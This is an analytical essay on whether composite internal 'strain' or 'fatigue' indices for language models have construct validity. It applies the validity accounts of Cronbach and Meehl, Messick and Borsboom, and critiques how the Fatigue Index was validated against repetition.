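# Can composite internal strain indices for language models have construct validity?

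## What would it mean for an internal strain score to be valid?

A strain index for a language model is a single number that combines several measurements of the running model. Its designers read it as a sign of how burdened the model is. Published indices are called names such as fatigue, stress, friction and stability. The measurements, or signals, come partly from the model's internal computations and partly from the text it produces. *Cognitive Fatigue in Autoregressive Transformers* (Marwah, Garimella and colleagues, 2026) proposed a Fatigue Index that runs from 0 to 1. Such an index might warn of trouble before it shows in the output, if the index measures what its name suggests. Whether it measures that is a question of validity, which psychologists have debated since the 1950s for tests of intelligence, anxiety and personality.

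Suppose a company uses a language model as an agent to move a large body of software from one database to another. The model plans, runs commands and edits files for hours with little supervision. A dashboard shows a strain score of 0.3 at the start and 0.8 in the fourth hour. The engineer on duty can let the run continue, restart it with a summary of the work so far, or review the last hour's changes by hand. Each option has drawbacks, and the sensible choice depends on what produced the 0.8. It might be a long message history, a hard stretch of the task, an approaching failure, or some condition of the model that can properly be called strain. Some systems act on such a score without an engineer. *Chatsparent* (2026) describes a demonstration program that computes a fatigue score at every step and intervenes in text generation when the score leaves a safe region.

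### What a monitor can read inside a language model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A program picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The model does its computation in a stack of layers. The model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers. It keeps a list of 4,096 numbers at every token position, and each layer adds to these numbers. These intermediate numbers are called activations. After the last layer, a final step turns the numbers at the latest position into a score for each token in the vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities.

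Information moves between positions through attention. For each token, a layer computes weights over earlier tokens and draws most on those with the largest weights. No position can draw on later ones, so only the latest position has access to the whole text. A monitor can record how much weight still goes to the original instructions after several hours. But Millière and Buckner (2024) warn in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* that attention patterns in a given layer have limited power to explain how the model produces its output.

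Another common signal is next-token entropy, a measure of how spread out the probabilities for the next token are. *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) uses the standard formula, which in simplified notation is

$$H_t = -\sum_{v} p_t(v)\,\log p_t(v)$$

where $p_t(v)$ is the probability of token $v$ at step $t$ and the sum runs over the vocabulary. Take a vocabulary of only four tokens. If the model gives one of them a probability of 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, the entropy is about 0.17 in natural logarithms. If it gives each of them 0.25, the entropy is about 1.39, the highest value that four options allow. The figure belongs to the whole distribution and not to the token that the program happens to pick, as *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) points out, so the same word can come with low entropy in one sentence and high entropy in the next.

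*Unified Data Selection for LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that the vast majority of tokens in two collections of mathematical reasoning had very low entropy. The top 0.5 per cent started at about 1.55 in one collection and 1.60 in the other, and these tokens typically appeared where the argument could go more than one way. A burst of entropy may therefore mark an ordinary decision rather than a model that has lost track of the argument, which makes entropy hard to interpret as a sign of strain. The meaning of a given value also varies, because absolute entropy falls as a model becomes more confident in training. *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing* sets its threshold separately for each text for this reason.

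Researchers also work on the activations directly. They can train a probe, a simple classifier, to read some property off them, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. Millière and Buckner give the analogy of block letters thrown into a pond. Someone with the right apparatus could recover the word from the ripples, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents the word or does anything with it. To find out whether a model uses what a probe detects, researchers have to intervene, for example by steering. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) analyses a method in which researchers compute a direction from two sets of prompts, one positive and one negative for some concept, and add it to the activations at a chosen layer with a chosen strength. For concepts such as depression and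 joy, the probability that the concept appeared in the output followed an S-shaped curve as the strength grew. Steering can therefore show that a direction affects behaviour, but it does not show what moves the activations along that direction in an ordinary run, which is the harder part of interpreting the engineer's 0.8.

### Three accounts of construct validity

Nobody can observe strain in a model directly. Psychologists call such a property a construct. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) defined the term, for psychology, as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". Construct validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support reading a score as a measure of the construct it is named after. There are three influential accounts of what construct validity requires, and whether the dashboard meets the requirements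 depends on the account.

Cronbach and Meehl held that a construct gets its meaning from the laws in which it occurs. They called the system of these laws a nomological network, which links constructs to one another and, at some points, to things that people can observe. In their example, a test correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. Reporting this correlation requires no interpretation, but claiming that the test measures proneness to anxiety does, because it might instead measure academic ambition. If the test also correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or vocational aims, the anxiety interpretation gains support and the ambition interpretation becomes hard to maintain.

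A designer defending the 0.8 in this way would have to write down the laws of strain before looking at the data. Perhaps strain rises when instructions pile up and conflict, rises even on tasks the model still gets right, falls when the same task restarts with a clean history, and does not depend on whether the text is in English or Finnish. The 0.8 then indicates strain to the extent that such predictions hold. If one fails, the index, the theory or the experiment may be at fault, and the failure alone does not show which. A designer who changes the theory to fit must test it again on fresh data. The network of laws must also be public. Cronbach and Meehl imagine one researcher who uses "aggressiveness" for open assault and another who includes repressed hostility. Evidence that persuades the second that a test measures aggressiveness will persuade the first that it does not. Designers who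 speak of fatigue, stress and friction without stating what each implies risk the same disagreement.

One objection is that real nomological networks are seldom good enough to establish validity. The psychometrician Denny Borsboom wrote in his dissertation, *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement*, that what psychologists call a nomological network is usually "nomological sketchwork", too vague to rule much out. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, replies that this is partly because it is hard to give the same people dozens of tests, whereas it is easy to run another test on a language model. Easier testing helps with that part of the problem, but researchers still need a theory to test.

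Samuel Messick's *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) treats validity as a judgement about how far evidence and theory support the interpretations and actions that people base on a score. A strain score of 0.8 may therefore justify reading through the last hour's changes but not throwing them away. Messick also named two threats to validity. In construct underrepresentation, a measure leaves out part of the construct, as when a strain index includes entropy but misses the effect of conflicting instructions. In construct-irrelevant variance, something unrelated to the construct affects the score, such as the length of the documents in the task.

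Messick includes the consequences of using a score in its validity, but harm counts against validity only when it comes from a fault in the measurement. Suppose the company restarts every run that reaches 0.8, and the customers with the longest documents keep losing work. If their runs score high only because length inflates the index, the index is to that extent invalid. If long documents really do strain the model, the index is measuring strain correctly and the problem is the company's restart policy. Freiesleben objects that this account makes validity very broad while offering little help in working out what the construct is. That is a serious gap for strain, because the construct is new and its content is disputed.

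Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) give the most demanding account in *The Concept of Validity*. They hold that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test's scores. They want validation research to focus on how the attribute affects the score, rather than on correlations with other attributes. On this view, the dashboard's reading of 0.8 measures strain only if the model has some state of strain and a change in that state caused the rise from 0.3. If there is no such state, the index doesn't measure strain, however well it predicts failures.

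Language models seem well suited to a causal test because researchers can alter any activation and observe the result. Millière and Buckner give the usual criterion that one variable causes another if some possible intervention on the first would change the second while everything else stays fixed. But an index that contains entropy will rise whenever someone raises the entropy, simply because of how the index is calculated, so the rise is not evidence of strain. The experimenter needs to identify strain independently of the index, then show that changing it changes the score. Freiesleben doubts that current knowledge of model internals is sufficient for this, since researchers have mainly traced mechanisms for narrow tasks such as addition or recalling facts about particular places.

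Hood (2009), in *Validity in Psychological Testing and Scientific Realism*, describes Borsboom and Messick as disagreeing over whether validity belongs to the instrument or to the inferences people draw from it. Freiesleben mentions a proposal to treat all three accounts as complementary, which seems right for strain, at least as a matter of method. If a state of strain exists and causes the signals, they will be systematically correlated, so failing to find the predicted pattern defeats the causal argument too, although finding it does not show that the state exists.

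### Kinds of evidence

Predictive validity is how well a score forecasts an outcome measured later and independently. A strain index has it if the score in the second hour forecasts whether the migrated software fails its tests in the sixth. The measurement must be independent because if a team counts a run as failed partly due to its high strain score, the score can correlate with failure even if it forecasts nothing. Some measurements of language models do pass this kind of test. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) cites an inventory, adapted from a psychological test of implicit associations, whose scores correlated above 0.85 with the sentiment of text the models later wrote.

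The usual summary of such a forecast is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen failed run has a higher score than a randomly chosen successful run. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. For example, suppose two failed runs have strain scores of 0.8 and 0.5, and three successful runs have scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The failed run scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of one failed and one successful run, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

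An AUROC measures only how well the score ranks failed runs above sound ones. It does not show that a strain of 0.8 means an 80 per cent chance of failure, and it does not reflect how rare failures are. Suppose one run in a hundred fails, and an alarm threshold catches 90 per cent of failures but also goes off in 10 per cent of sound runs. In 1,000 runs, the alarm goes off for 9 of the 10 failures and 99 of the 990 sound runs, so only about one alarm in twelve signals a real failure.

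A score has incremental validity if it improves prediction beyond what simpler, already available measures achieve. If adding a strain score to the number of tokens so far doesn't improve predictions of failure, the strain score has no incremental validity. This may be the most practical of the tests for anyone considering installing a monitor, because tokens are easy to count.

Convergent validity is agreement with other measures of the same construct. A strain index built from entropy and attention should agree, for example, with an independently trained probe that detects overload from the model's activations. The other measure has to work differently. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) shows why with data on animal drives. When experimenters measured hunger and thirst with the same activity wheel, the two correlated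 at 0.87, about as high as each measure's correlation with itself on a second occasion (0.83 and 0.92). Much of what the wheel recorded was evidently an effect of the wheel itself. Two strain indices that both rely on entropy will agree for a similar reason.

Agreement can also come from a shared mistake. *Correct Codes for the Wrong Reasons?* (Pita, 2026) discusses a study in which ChatGPT and human raters judged romantic attraction from transcripts of speed dates. Their ratings correlated at 0.21 to 0.35 with each other, but at only about 0.12 with whether the daters exchanged contact details. Both treated negation as a sign of rejection, although it weakly predicted attraction in these conversations. Sometimes measures that share a name disagree. *From Prompts to Constructs* cites a model that scored low on extraversion in a personality questionnaire but wrote highly extraverted answers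 to open-ended scenarios.

A measure has discriminant validity if it is distinct from measures of different things. A strain index would lack it if the index actually measured task difficulty or text length. Campbell and Fiske stressed that a test can fail by correlating too highly with tests of something else. Their classic case is R. L. Thorndike's 1936 study of a social intelligence test. Three parts of the test correlated with one another at only 0.23 to 0.31, and correlated more strongly with parts of a test of general mental alertness, so the results gave no support to social intelligence as a separate ability.

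A score's correlation with something it isn't meant to measure gives a rough estimate of how much of the score is irrelevant. Cronbach and Meehl reasoned that if creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge, then at least 16 per cent (0.40 squared) of the creativity test's reliable variance has nothing to do with creativity. The same calculation would apply to strain and text length if the designer had first defined strain as independent of length.

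Researchers who evaluate language models gather evidence of this sort unevenly. In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a rule for scoring them, from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Of these, 78.2 per cent defined the phenomenon they set out to measure, but 47.8 per cent of the definitions were contested. Evidence of construct validity accompanied 53.4 per cent of the benchmarks, counting even authors' suggestions that their design better captured what users intend. Only 16.0 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. These percentages are approximate because the reviewers agreed only moderately when two of them coded the same article. Benchmarks score a model's answers and not its internal state, but the review still bears closely on composite strain indices.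 In 61.2 per cent of the benchmarks, the phenomenon was a composite of several abilities, and Bean and colleagues recommend also measuring the components of such a phenomenon separately.

Psychological measures are not always validated either. Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few researchers have followed Cronbach and Meehl's advice to test their measures against a network of predictions, and that the construct validity of many popular measures is therefore unknown.

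### Useful, predictive, or a measure of strain

People who defend a strain index may be claiming that it is useful, that it predicts something, or that it measures strain. These claims need different evidence, but evidence for one is often treated as evidence for another.

A score is useful if people make better decisions with it than without it. That depends on the downsides of acting on it, how rare failures are and what else the dashboard shows. A score can be useful without predicting anything. An alarm that went off at random might improve the company's results because it made engineers check the work more often. Conversely, a score that predicts well may be useless if it rises only after the damage is done, or if eleven alarms in twelve are false and the engineers stop checking.

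A score can predict outcomes without measuring strain. Messick's example is a test of subject knowledge that is full of difficult prose. The reading load does no harm if the test is only meant to predict performance in a job that demands both knowledge and reading, but it contaminates the result if the test is meant to measure how much a candidate knows. Similarly, a strain index that mostly reflects text length could forecast failures in long tasks quite well and still be a poor measure of strain. Conversely, a sound index might show that a model is under real strain even though its work comes out correct.

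The engineer can reasonably rely on the AUROC alone for tasks just like those on which it was measured. Cronbach and Meehl explained why other tasks require more. Their anxiety test could predict sweaty palms in failing students without anyone mentioning anxiety, but a counsellor has to make forecasts about situations in which nobody has tried the test, and those forecasts rest on what is known about anxiety in general. Similarly, a correlation between the strain score and wrong answers in short question-answering tests does not by itself justify any conclusion about a six-hour database migration, and still less about whether the model will deceive its users. To apply the result there, somebody has to argue that the same property is involved in both settings, which is a claim about the construct.

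Cronbach and Meehl wrote that until there is evidence that a test is valid, a user has no justification for basing "terminal decisions" on it and may treat it at best as a source of suggestions to check against other evidence. By that standard, an unvalidated strain score of 0.8 is a reason to open the log and review the last hour's changes, but not to discard them, and a score of 0.3 would not justify skipping the review.

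## How is the Fatigue Index built, and what does its validation show?

The Fatigue Index of Marwah and colleagues is the most fully specified strain index and the easiest to check, because they give a formula, fixed weights and several tables of results. They define cognitive fatigue as a gradual loss of coherence, calibration and reliability while a model generates a long text. On their account, a fatigued model attends less to its instructions, its internal state drifts from its starting point, and its predictions become too confident or too uncertain. The index measures each of these changes with a separate signal and takes a weighted sum of the three, so we can work out what might make up a reading such as the engineer's 0.8.

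### From three signals to one number

Each layer has several attention heads that run in parallel, and each head divides a total weight of 1 among the tokens so far. Marwah and colleagues compute the attention signal, $A_t$, by adding up the weight that each head in the last layer gives to the first 64 tokens of the prompt, then averaging over the heads. The drift signal, $D_t$, is the straight-line distance between the last layer's activations at the current token and at the final token of the prompt. The entropy signal, $E_t$, is the entropy of the next-token distribution.

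The signals have different units, so the formula converts each into a penalty between 0 and 1, where 1 is worst:

$$\phi_A = 1 - A_t \qquad\qquad \phi_D = \min\left(\frac{D_t}{\kappa},\, 1\right)$$

$$\phi_E = \begin{cases} (3.8 - E_t)/3.8 & \text{if } E_t < 3.8 \\ 0 & \text{if } 3.8 \le E_t \le 5.0 \\ \min\left((E_t - 5.0)/\beta,\, 1\right) & \text{if } E_t > 5.0 \end{cases}$$

Here $\kappa$ is the drift at which the penalty reaches its maximum, and $\beta$ sets how fast the penalty grows when entropy is too high. Entropy between 3.8 and 5.0 carries no penalty, and Marwah and colleagues call this range the "healthy band". They fixed the constants after a small preliminary run and kept them for all the reported experiments. Their list of settings gives neither $\kappa$ nor $\beta$, so anyone who wants to compute the index has to look for them in the released code. The index itself is

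$$FI_t = 0.40\,\phi_A + 0.25\,\phi_D + 0.35\,\phi_E$$

Suppose the model gives a fifth of its attention to the start of the prompt, the entropy is 1.9, and drift has reached 0.4 of its cap. The penalties are 0.8 for attention, 0.5 for entropy and 0.4 for drift. After weighting, they are 0.32, 0.175 and 0.10, which add up to an index of 0.595. Marwah and colleagues smooth the index over a window of five, switch the alarm on at 0.50, and switch it off only when the index falls to 0.40. A sustained reading of 0.595 would trigger the alarm.

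They justify this form with five axioms. A fatigue score should rise when any signal gets worse, keep the same ordering when somebody rescales a signal, stay between 0 and 1, change smoothly, and split into a contribution from each signal. Marwah and colleagues present the axioms as design requirements and not as facts about language models, and they add that the axioms do not determine the weights. (The requirement about rescaling also conflicts with using a weighted sum at all.)

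### A healthy band above most tokens

An entropy of 3.8 is equivalent to choosing evenly among about 45 tokens, since $e^{3.8}$ is about 45, and an entropy of 5.0 is equivalent to choosing among about 148. This is a lot of uncertainty to require of a healthy model. A model that knows the answer to a question and gives it correctly might have an entropy of 0.2. Its entropy penalty would then be (3.8 − 0.2)/3.8, or about 0.95. If attention and drift are the same as in the example above, the index rises from 0.595 to about 0.75, even though the model answered correctly.

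Such low values are common. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* measured entropy at over a million tokens that the model Qwen3-8B wrote while solving competition mathematics problems. About half of the tokens had an entropy below 0.01, and only 20 per cent were above 0.672. The Fatigue Index formula would give four in five of these tokens an entropy penalty of at least 0.82. The lowest-entropy tokens were often word endings, code fragments and parts of mathematical expressions. An agent that migrates a database writes a lot of code, so it would probably score high on this term from the start.

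Low entropy can even be a good sign. *How Chain-of-Thought Works?* (2025) found that correct answers consistently had lower entropy than incorrect ones, and that step-by-step prompts lowered a model's entropy substantially. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* also tested the effect of entropy directly by changing the temperature, a setting that flattens the distribution when raised and sharpens it when lowered. Raising it at the 20 per cent of tokens with the highest entropy improved results, and lowering it there made them worse. Raising it at the other 80 per cent could make the model write nonsense. So more uncertainty does help at some tokens, as Marwah and colleagues suppose, but a model seems to need low entropy at most tokens to work properly.

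Marwah and colleagues report the mean entropy of nine models in their appendix, and all nine means are below 3.8. The problem is therefore not limited to Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model for which they may not have intended their band. The last column below applies their formula to each mean.

| Model | Type | Mean entropy | Penalty at that entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-RW-1B | base | 3.587 | 0.06 |
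| Falcon-7B-Instruct | instruction-tuned | 3.375 | 0.11 |
| OPT-1.3B | base | 3.242 | 0.15 |
| BLOOM-3B | base | 3.156 | 0.17 |
| Falcon-7B | base | 2.826 | 0.26 |
| OPT-13B | base | 2.304 | 0.39 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B-Chat | instruction-tuned | 1.430 | 0.62 |
| StableLM-Zephyr-3B | instruction-tuned | 1.004 | 0.74 |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | instruction-tuned | 0.306 | 0.92 |

Within the OPT family, the 13-billion-parameter model gets a higher penalty than the 1.3-billion-parameter model. Base models are trained only to continue text, while instruction-tuned models are trained further to follow requests. Marwah and colleagues interpret the results as evidence that small instruction-tuned models tire faster than base models and that the trend reverses at 7 billion parameters. The reversal is based on a single pair, the two Falcon-7B models, and they acknowledge that differences in design and training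 data confound the comparison. Llama-2-13B-Chat had such low entropy because it fell into stock refusals. They call this "safety fatigue", but a model can decline requests in fixed wording without being in a worse state than at the start, and the entropy term does not distinguish this from deterioration.

The same research group used a different entropy band in its demonstration program. *Chatsparent* set the healthy range for Falcon-7B-Instruct at 1.5 to 3.0, which does not overlap with 3.8 to 5.0. The model's mean entropy in the table, 3.375, falls between the two. Part of the difference may come from numerical precision, because the demonstration ran a compressed version of the model. Still, a healthy range that changes this much for one model cannot be a general standard.

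*Chatsparent* also shows that an index can improve without any improvement in the model. One of its interventions adjusts the temperature to keep entropy near 2.8, which is inside the paper's healthy band. On one sample question, this lowered the mean index from 0.36 to 0.31. Moving entropy into the band removes the entropy penalty, so the index should fall somewhat even if the answer is no better. The published comparison gives the index and the running time, but not whether the answer was right.

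### Tests against repetition

The main validation used OPT-2.7B, a base model with 2.7 billion parameters that is not among the nine models above. Marwah and colleagues analysed 27,405 generated texts of at most 120 tokens each. They took 7,405 prompts from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts, 10,000 from SQuAD, which tests reading comprehension, and 10,000 from TriviaQA, which tests general knowledge. They measured failure by the repetition ratio, the share of generated tokens that exactly repeat an earlier sequence. The ratio was high, averaging between 0.40 and 0.47.

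The mean index was 0.815 on HotpotQA, 0.812 on SQuAD and 0.833 on TriviaQA, so a value near 0.8 was typical in these experiments. On all three datasets the index rose sharply within the first five tokens, then more slowly, and levelled off near 0.94. Marwah and colleagues conclude that fatigue is intrinsic to long generation and does not depend on the task. However, five tokens is very early for fatigue to appear. Part of the initial jump follows from the definition of drift, which is zero at the last token of the prompt and can only increase from there. Since all three curves come from one model and one formula, they may be similar more because of the formula than because of fatigue.

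The main result is a correlation between the Fatigue Index and the repetition ratio. Over the full text, Spearman's correlation, which compares how two measures rank the same texts and equals 1 when the rankings are identical, was 0.848 on HotpotQA, 0.820 on TriviaQA and 0.856 on SQuAD. These values are high, so the index tends to be higher in texts that repeat themselves more. Because both measures cover the same stretch of text, the correlations don't show whether the index is high before the repetition starts.

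When Marwah and colleagues used only the first 20 tokens, which is closer to a forecast, the correlations fell to 0.425, 0.404 and 0.375. They explain that degradation is cumulative, so a few early tokens contain little information about it. Even if that is true, the index gives weak warning when a warning would be most useful. It is unclear from their description whether they also measured repetition over only the first 20 tokens. If they did, even the lower correlations do not show that the index can forecast repetition.

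For HotpotQA, Marwah and colleagues also report how well the index identifies the worst texts, defined as the quarter with the highest repetition ratios (about 0.6 or more). The AUROC was 0.976 for the index, 0.954 for entropy alone, 0.929 for drift alone and 0.307 for attention alone. If each of the worst texts is paired with each of the other texts, entropy alone ranks about 46 in every 1,000 pairs wrongly, and the index about 24. This is a real gain in incremental validity over entropy alone. They give no confidence intervals, but with 7,405 texts the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. A comparison with an index of only entropy and drift would be more informative, because it would show whether attention contributed anything.

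The appendix also checks the index's stability. The mean index was 0.854 with each of two random seeds, and 0.858 when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. A measure needs to be reproducible, but an index that measured only text length would be reproducible too. Another experiment compared the usual 16-bit precision with a compressed 4-bit version. Attention and drift hardly changed in the 4-bit version, while entropy fell further and fluctuated more. Marwah and colleagues disclose that they reconstructed the 4-bit entropy curve in their main plot from summary statistics after a plotting error, but two other plots in the appendix show a similar pattern.

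### The overlap between entropy and repetition

A more basic problem with the correlation with repetition is that a repeating model has low entropy almost by definition. Chen and Wang (2026) show how this happens in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* They gave eleven open models a short passage, such as a sentence, repeated up to 200 times, and recorded the probability at each position of the token that would continue the loop. This probability rose steeply over the first few repetitions. After 200 repetitions, the median log-odds of continuing ranged from 6 to 18 across the models, and log-odds of 6 correspond to a probability of 0.9975. *FOCUS & RePAIR* (2026) reports the same rapid saturation for a single repeated sentence.

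When one token has a probability of 0.9975, the entropy is below 0.05 even if the remaining 0.0025 is spread evenly over a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, so the entropy penalty is about 0.99. Looping text therefore raises the Fatigue Index mathematically, whether or not fatigue exists. The correlation of 0.82 to 0.86 is, to a considerable extent, between repetition and one of its own effects.

Low entropy also helps to keep a loop going. Most systems use top-p sampling, which keeps the most probable tokens until their combined probability reaches a set limit and discards the rest. Marwah and colleagues set the limit at 0.95, so once a single token has a probability of 0.95 or more, the program has to pick it. Chen and Wang call such a position locked. With a limit of 0.9, between 71 and 100 per cent of their test passages, depending on the model, remained locked through the last ten repetitions.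 None did when they sampled from the whole vocabulary. A system can therefore get stuck in a loop because of how the program samples, and a state of strain in the model isn't needed to explain it.

Marwah and colleagues acknowledge that repetition and entropy are not fully independent. They reply that the index has a higher AUROC than entropy alone, but concede that this only partly answers the concern. Drift seems to add something, but most of the index's performance could still come from entropy, which reached an AUROC of 0.954 on its own.

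The overlap matters more because a program can find repetition in the text without access to activations. Chen and Wang, for example, count a loop when a span of at least 4 tokens occurs at least 5 times in a row and the repetitions together cover at least 60 tokens. Marwah and colleagues do not compare their index with the obvious simpler alternative, a running count of repeated sequences. The Fatigue Index needs attention weights and activations that commercial services often withhold, so to be worth using, it would have to rise well before such a count does. A cleaner test would compute the index on the first half of each text and count repetition only in the second half.

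The failure rate in the test is also artificial, because Marwah and colleagues defined the worst quarter of texts as failures. In Chen and Wang's experiments, two newer models with default settings fell into loops in 0 and 7 per cent of responses to prose prompts, and in 21 and 16 per cent for prompts that asked for structured output such as tables. Their criterion for a loop is stricter, so the rates are not directly comparable. But where loops are rare, a larger share of alarms will be false at the same AUROC. Structured output also contains a lot of legitimate repetition, and users sometimes ask for verbatim copies.

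*Calibrated e-CUSUM Decoding for Quantized Reasoning Models* (2026) examined monitors for small compressed models. An obvious monitor compares the log-probability of each chosen token with the value expected under the model's own distribution. It misses confident loops, because both values are then close to zero and barely differ. The Fatigue Index avoids this problem by penalising low entropy, which means it also penalises confident correct text. The study found that careful calibration turned a useless alarm into a selective one. It also found that, on a set of school mathematics problems, these models failed mainly by not stopping rather than by looping. Validating a monitor against repetition alone would miss much of that failure.

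### The weight on attention

The AUROC of 0.307 for attention is worse than chance. The results table labels the signal as inverted, which presumably means that less attention gives a higher score, as in the index. On this reading, in about 69 per cent of pairs it was the severely repetitive text that paid more attention to the prompt. Attention pointed the wrong way, and yet it has the largest weight. (A possible explanation is that some loops copy phrases from the question, which would direct attention back to it, but nobody has tested this.)

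Marwah and colleagues reply that they chose the weights based on what each signal is meant to diagnose, not how well it detects repetition on its own. Attention has the largest weight because, in their view, it most directly governs whether a model follows instructions. This principle is reasonable. The definition of fatigue includes the loss of instructions, so an index of entropy and drift alone might underrepresent the construct, in Messick's terms. A signal for that loss need not predict repetition.

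The Fatigue Index paper presents no test of whether attention predicts instruction following. Its outcome is repetition, and it states that the index does not cover departures from instructions that do not show up as repetition. For the claim about attention, it cites *InFoBench* (2024), a benchmark with a metric for how many of the separate requirements in an instruction a model meets. *InFoBench* measures the outcome that attention is supposed to govern, so it could be used to test the weight given to attention, but it does not include such a test.

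*Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (2024), which they cite elsewhere, is more relevant. It attributes instability partly to the decay of attention to the prompt and proposes a method that raises this attention directly. The method replaces the prompt's share of attention, $\pi$, with $\pi^k$, where $k$ is between 0 and 1. With $k = 0.5$, a share of 0.09 becomes 0.30. Such an experiment could show whether more attention to the prompt makes a model follow its instructions better. A positive result would support including attention in the index, but not the specific weight of 0.40.

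The index probably does well despite its most heavily weighted signal pointing the wrong way because that signal, the attention term, hardly varies. The drift and entropy terms can add at most 0.60 to the index. For the average index to reach 0.94, the attention term has to contribute at least 0.34 of its possible 0.40, so the first 64 tokens of the prompt can receive no more than 15 per cent of the attention on average. The true figure may be much lower. Plots in an earlier copy of the paper by Marwah and colleagues show attention to the prompt at about 0.01 or less, although they may show the average weight per token instead of the sum in the formula. If the sum is about 0.01, the attention term adds about 0.396 to nearly every reading. Adding a constant does not change which texts score higher, so the term would have little effect on the AUROC.

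This would also cast doubt on another result. With a single threshold, the alarm switched on or off about 19 to 21 times in each text. With separate thresholds of 0.50 for switching on and 0.40 for switching off, it did so 1.4 to 1.7 times, a reduction of more than 91 per cent. But if attention alone contributes 0.396, the index can fall to 0.40 only when drift and entropy together add no more than 0.004, so the alarm would almost never switch off once it was on. The low number of switches therefore doesn't show that the alarm is on at the right times.

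Marwah and colleagues leave weight sensitivity as an open question in the main text, but their appendix plots the AUROC for many weightings. In the earlier copy, the plot's scale runs from about 0.935 to 0.975, and the chosen weights lie in a broad region of high values. The plot supports their claim that the result does not depend on a precise choice of weights, so it also gives little reason to prefer 0.40 to some other weight. The scale cannot include a weighting that uses only attention, since attention alone scored 0.307.

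Longer prompts lower the attention signal too. Marwah and colleagues added neutral filler to the prompt while keeping the question and the evidence the same, which helps separate length from difficulty. Attention to the prompt was close to zero throughout at 1,446 tokens and considerably higher at 192. Dilution explains some of the difference. If a head spread its attention evenly, the first 64 tokens would receive a third of it in a context of 192 tokens and about 4 per cent in one of 1,446. A fall in attention therefore does not show that the model has begun to ignore its instructions, and text length may be a common cause of several signals.

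### The abstract, the results and the stated limits

In their abstract, Marwah and colleagues write that the index predicts "task degradation" with an AUROC of 0.95 and repetition with a correlation of 0.94, "across nine models". Their results do not support this claim as stated. The results include no test of task accuracy, and in the section on prediction they write that comprehensive forecasting of accuracy is beyond the scope of the analysis. The highest correlation in that section is 0.856. The predictive tests use OPT-2.7B, while the comparison of nine models covers entropy and drift.

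The AUROC figures also vary slightly. The text gives 0.978 for the index and 0.951 for drift, described as the strongest single signal. The results table gives 0.976 and 0.929, and there entropy is the strongest signal at 0.954. Marwah and colleagues' project page gives a third set, 0.977 for the index and 0.930 for drift, next to the abstract's 0.95. The discrepancies for the index are trivial, but the text and table figures for drift differ by 0.022, which is exactly the index's advantage over entropy alone in the table. These discrepancies don't suggest that the index fails to detect repetition, but they do make the results table a better statement of the finding than the abstract.

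Marwah and colleagues are unusually frank about the index's limitations and acknowledge some version of most of the objections above. They say their main validated claim is that the index detects repetitive text as it is generated, and that the index does not cover hallucination or factual error. They describe it as a correlational indicator that does not directly measure an internal mechanism. They warn that absolute values are not comparable across arbitrary settings, that nobody has verified whether the weights transfer to other model families, and that the task itself can push entropy out of the healthy band. They also note that they have not compared the index with existing monitors or tested it on dialogue, code or tool use.

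Some of these caveats are new. In the earlier copy, Marwah and colleagues wrote that failures "are preceded by" changes in the signals. In the later version, they changed this to "are correlated with", which is what the evidence supports. Other descriptions have not been updated. In a summary for lay readers on the conference website, they still say that the index "reliably predicts when output quality is about to deteriorate".

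They state that a high score does not mean a text is harmful, false or unsafe, and that a low score does not guarantee reliable output. They call "cognitive fatigue" an intentional analogy and say it does not imply cognition or experience in the model. Under the account of Borsboom and his colleagues, this leaves open whether there is any attribute for the index to measure. They advise checking any threshold against task performance in each application before relying on it. The engineer with the database migration would have to do this from scratch, because the longest text in the validation is 120 tokens and none of the tasks involves code.

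## What other composite scores of internal state have been proposed?

The Fatigue Index mainly predicts repetition, which its entropy term partly measures. Other researchers compare their scores with deliberate changes to a prompt, different ways of generating text, safety failures, or human judgements of the response. The evidence ranges from a planned test of construct validity to formulas that nobody has yet tried on a model.

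### Load from the way a prompt is written

Cognitive load theory, a theory of human problem-solving, separates intrinsic load, which comes from a task's difficulty, from extraneous load, which comes from its presentation. *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models* (Gupta, Liu and Zou, 2026) applies this distinction to language models by posing the same problems in easier and harder forms. The harder forms added unrelated problems, made those problems more similar to the target, set a second task, shuffled the statements, or left one element for the model to infer. These changes often affected performance. Shuffling the statements of several mathematics problems together cut the average accuracy of five open models from 89.5 to 55.1 per cent, although the problems were still solvable.

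The Extraneous Load Score is computed from a single pass over the prompt, before the model writes anything. It uses 30 features, which describe the activations' size and concentration, how they change from layer to layer, and how closely the context aligns with the question. A small neural network turns these features into a number between 0 and 1. The network learns its weights from pairs of prompts, in which the easier presentation is labelled 0 and the harder one 1. Each model gets its own network, so a score of 0.8 may not mean the same thing in two models.

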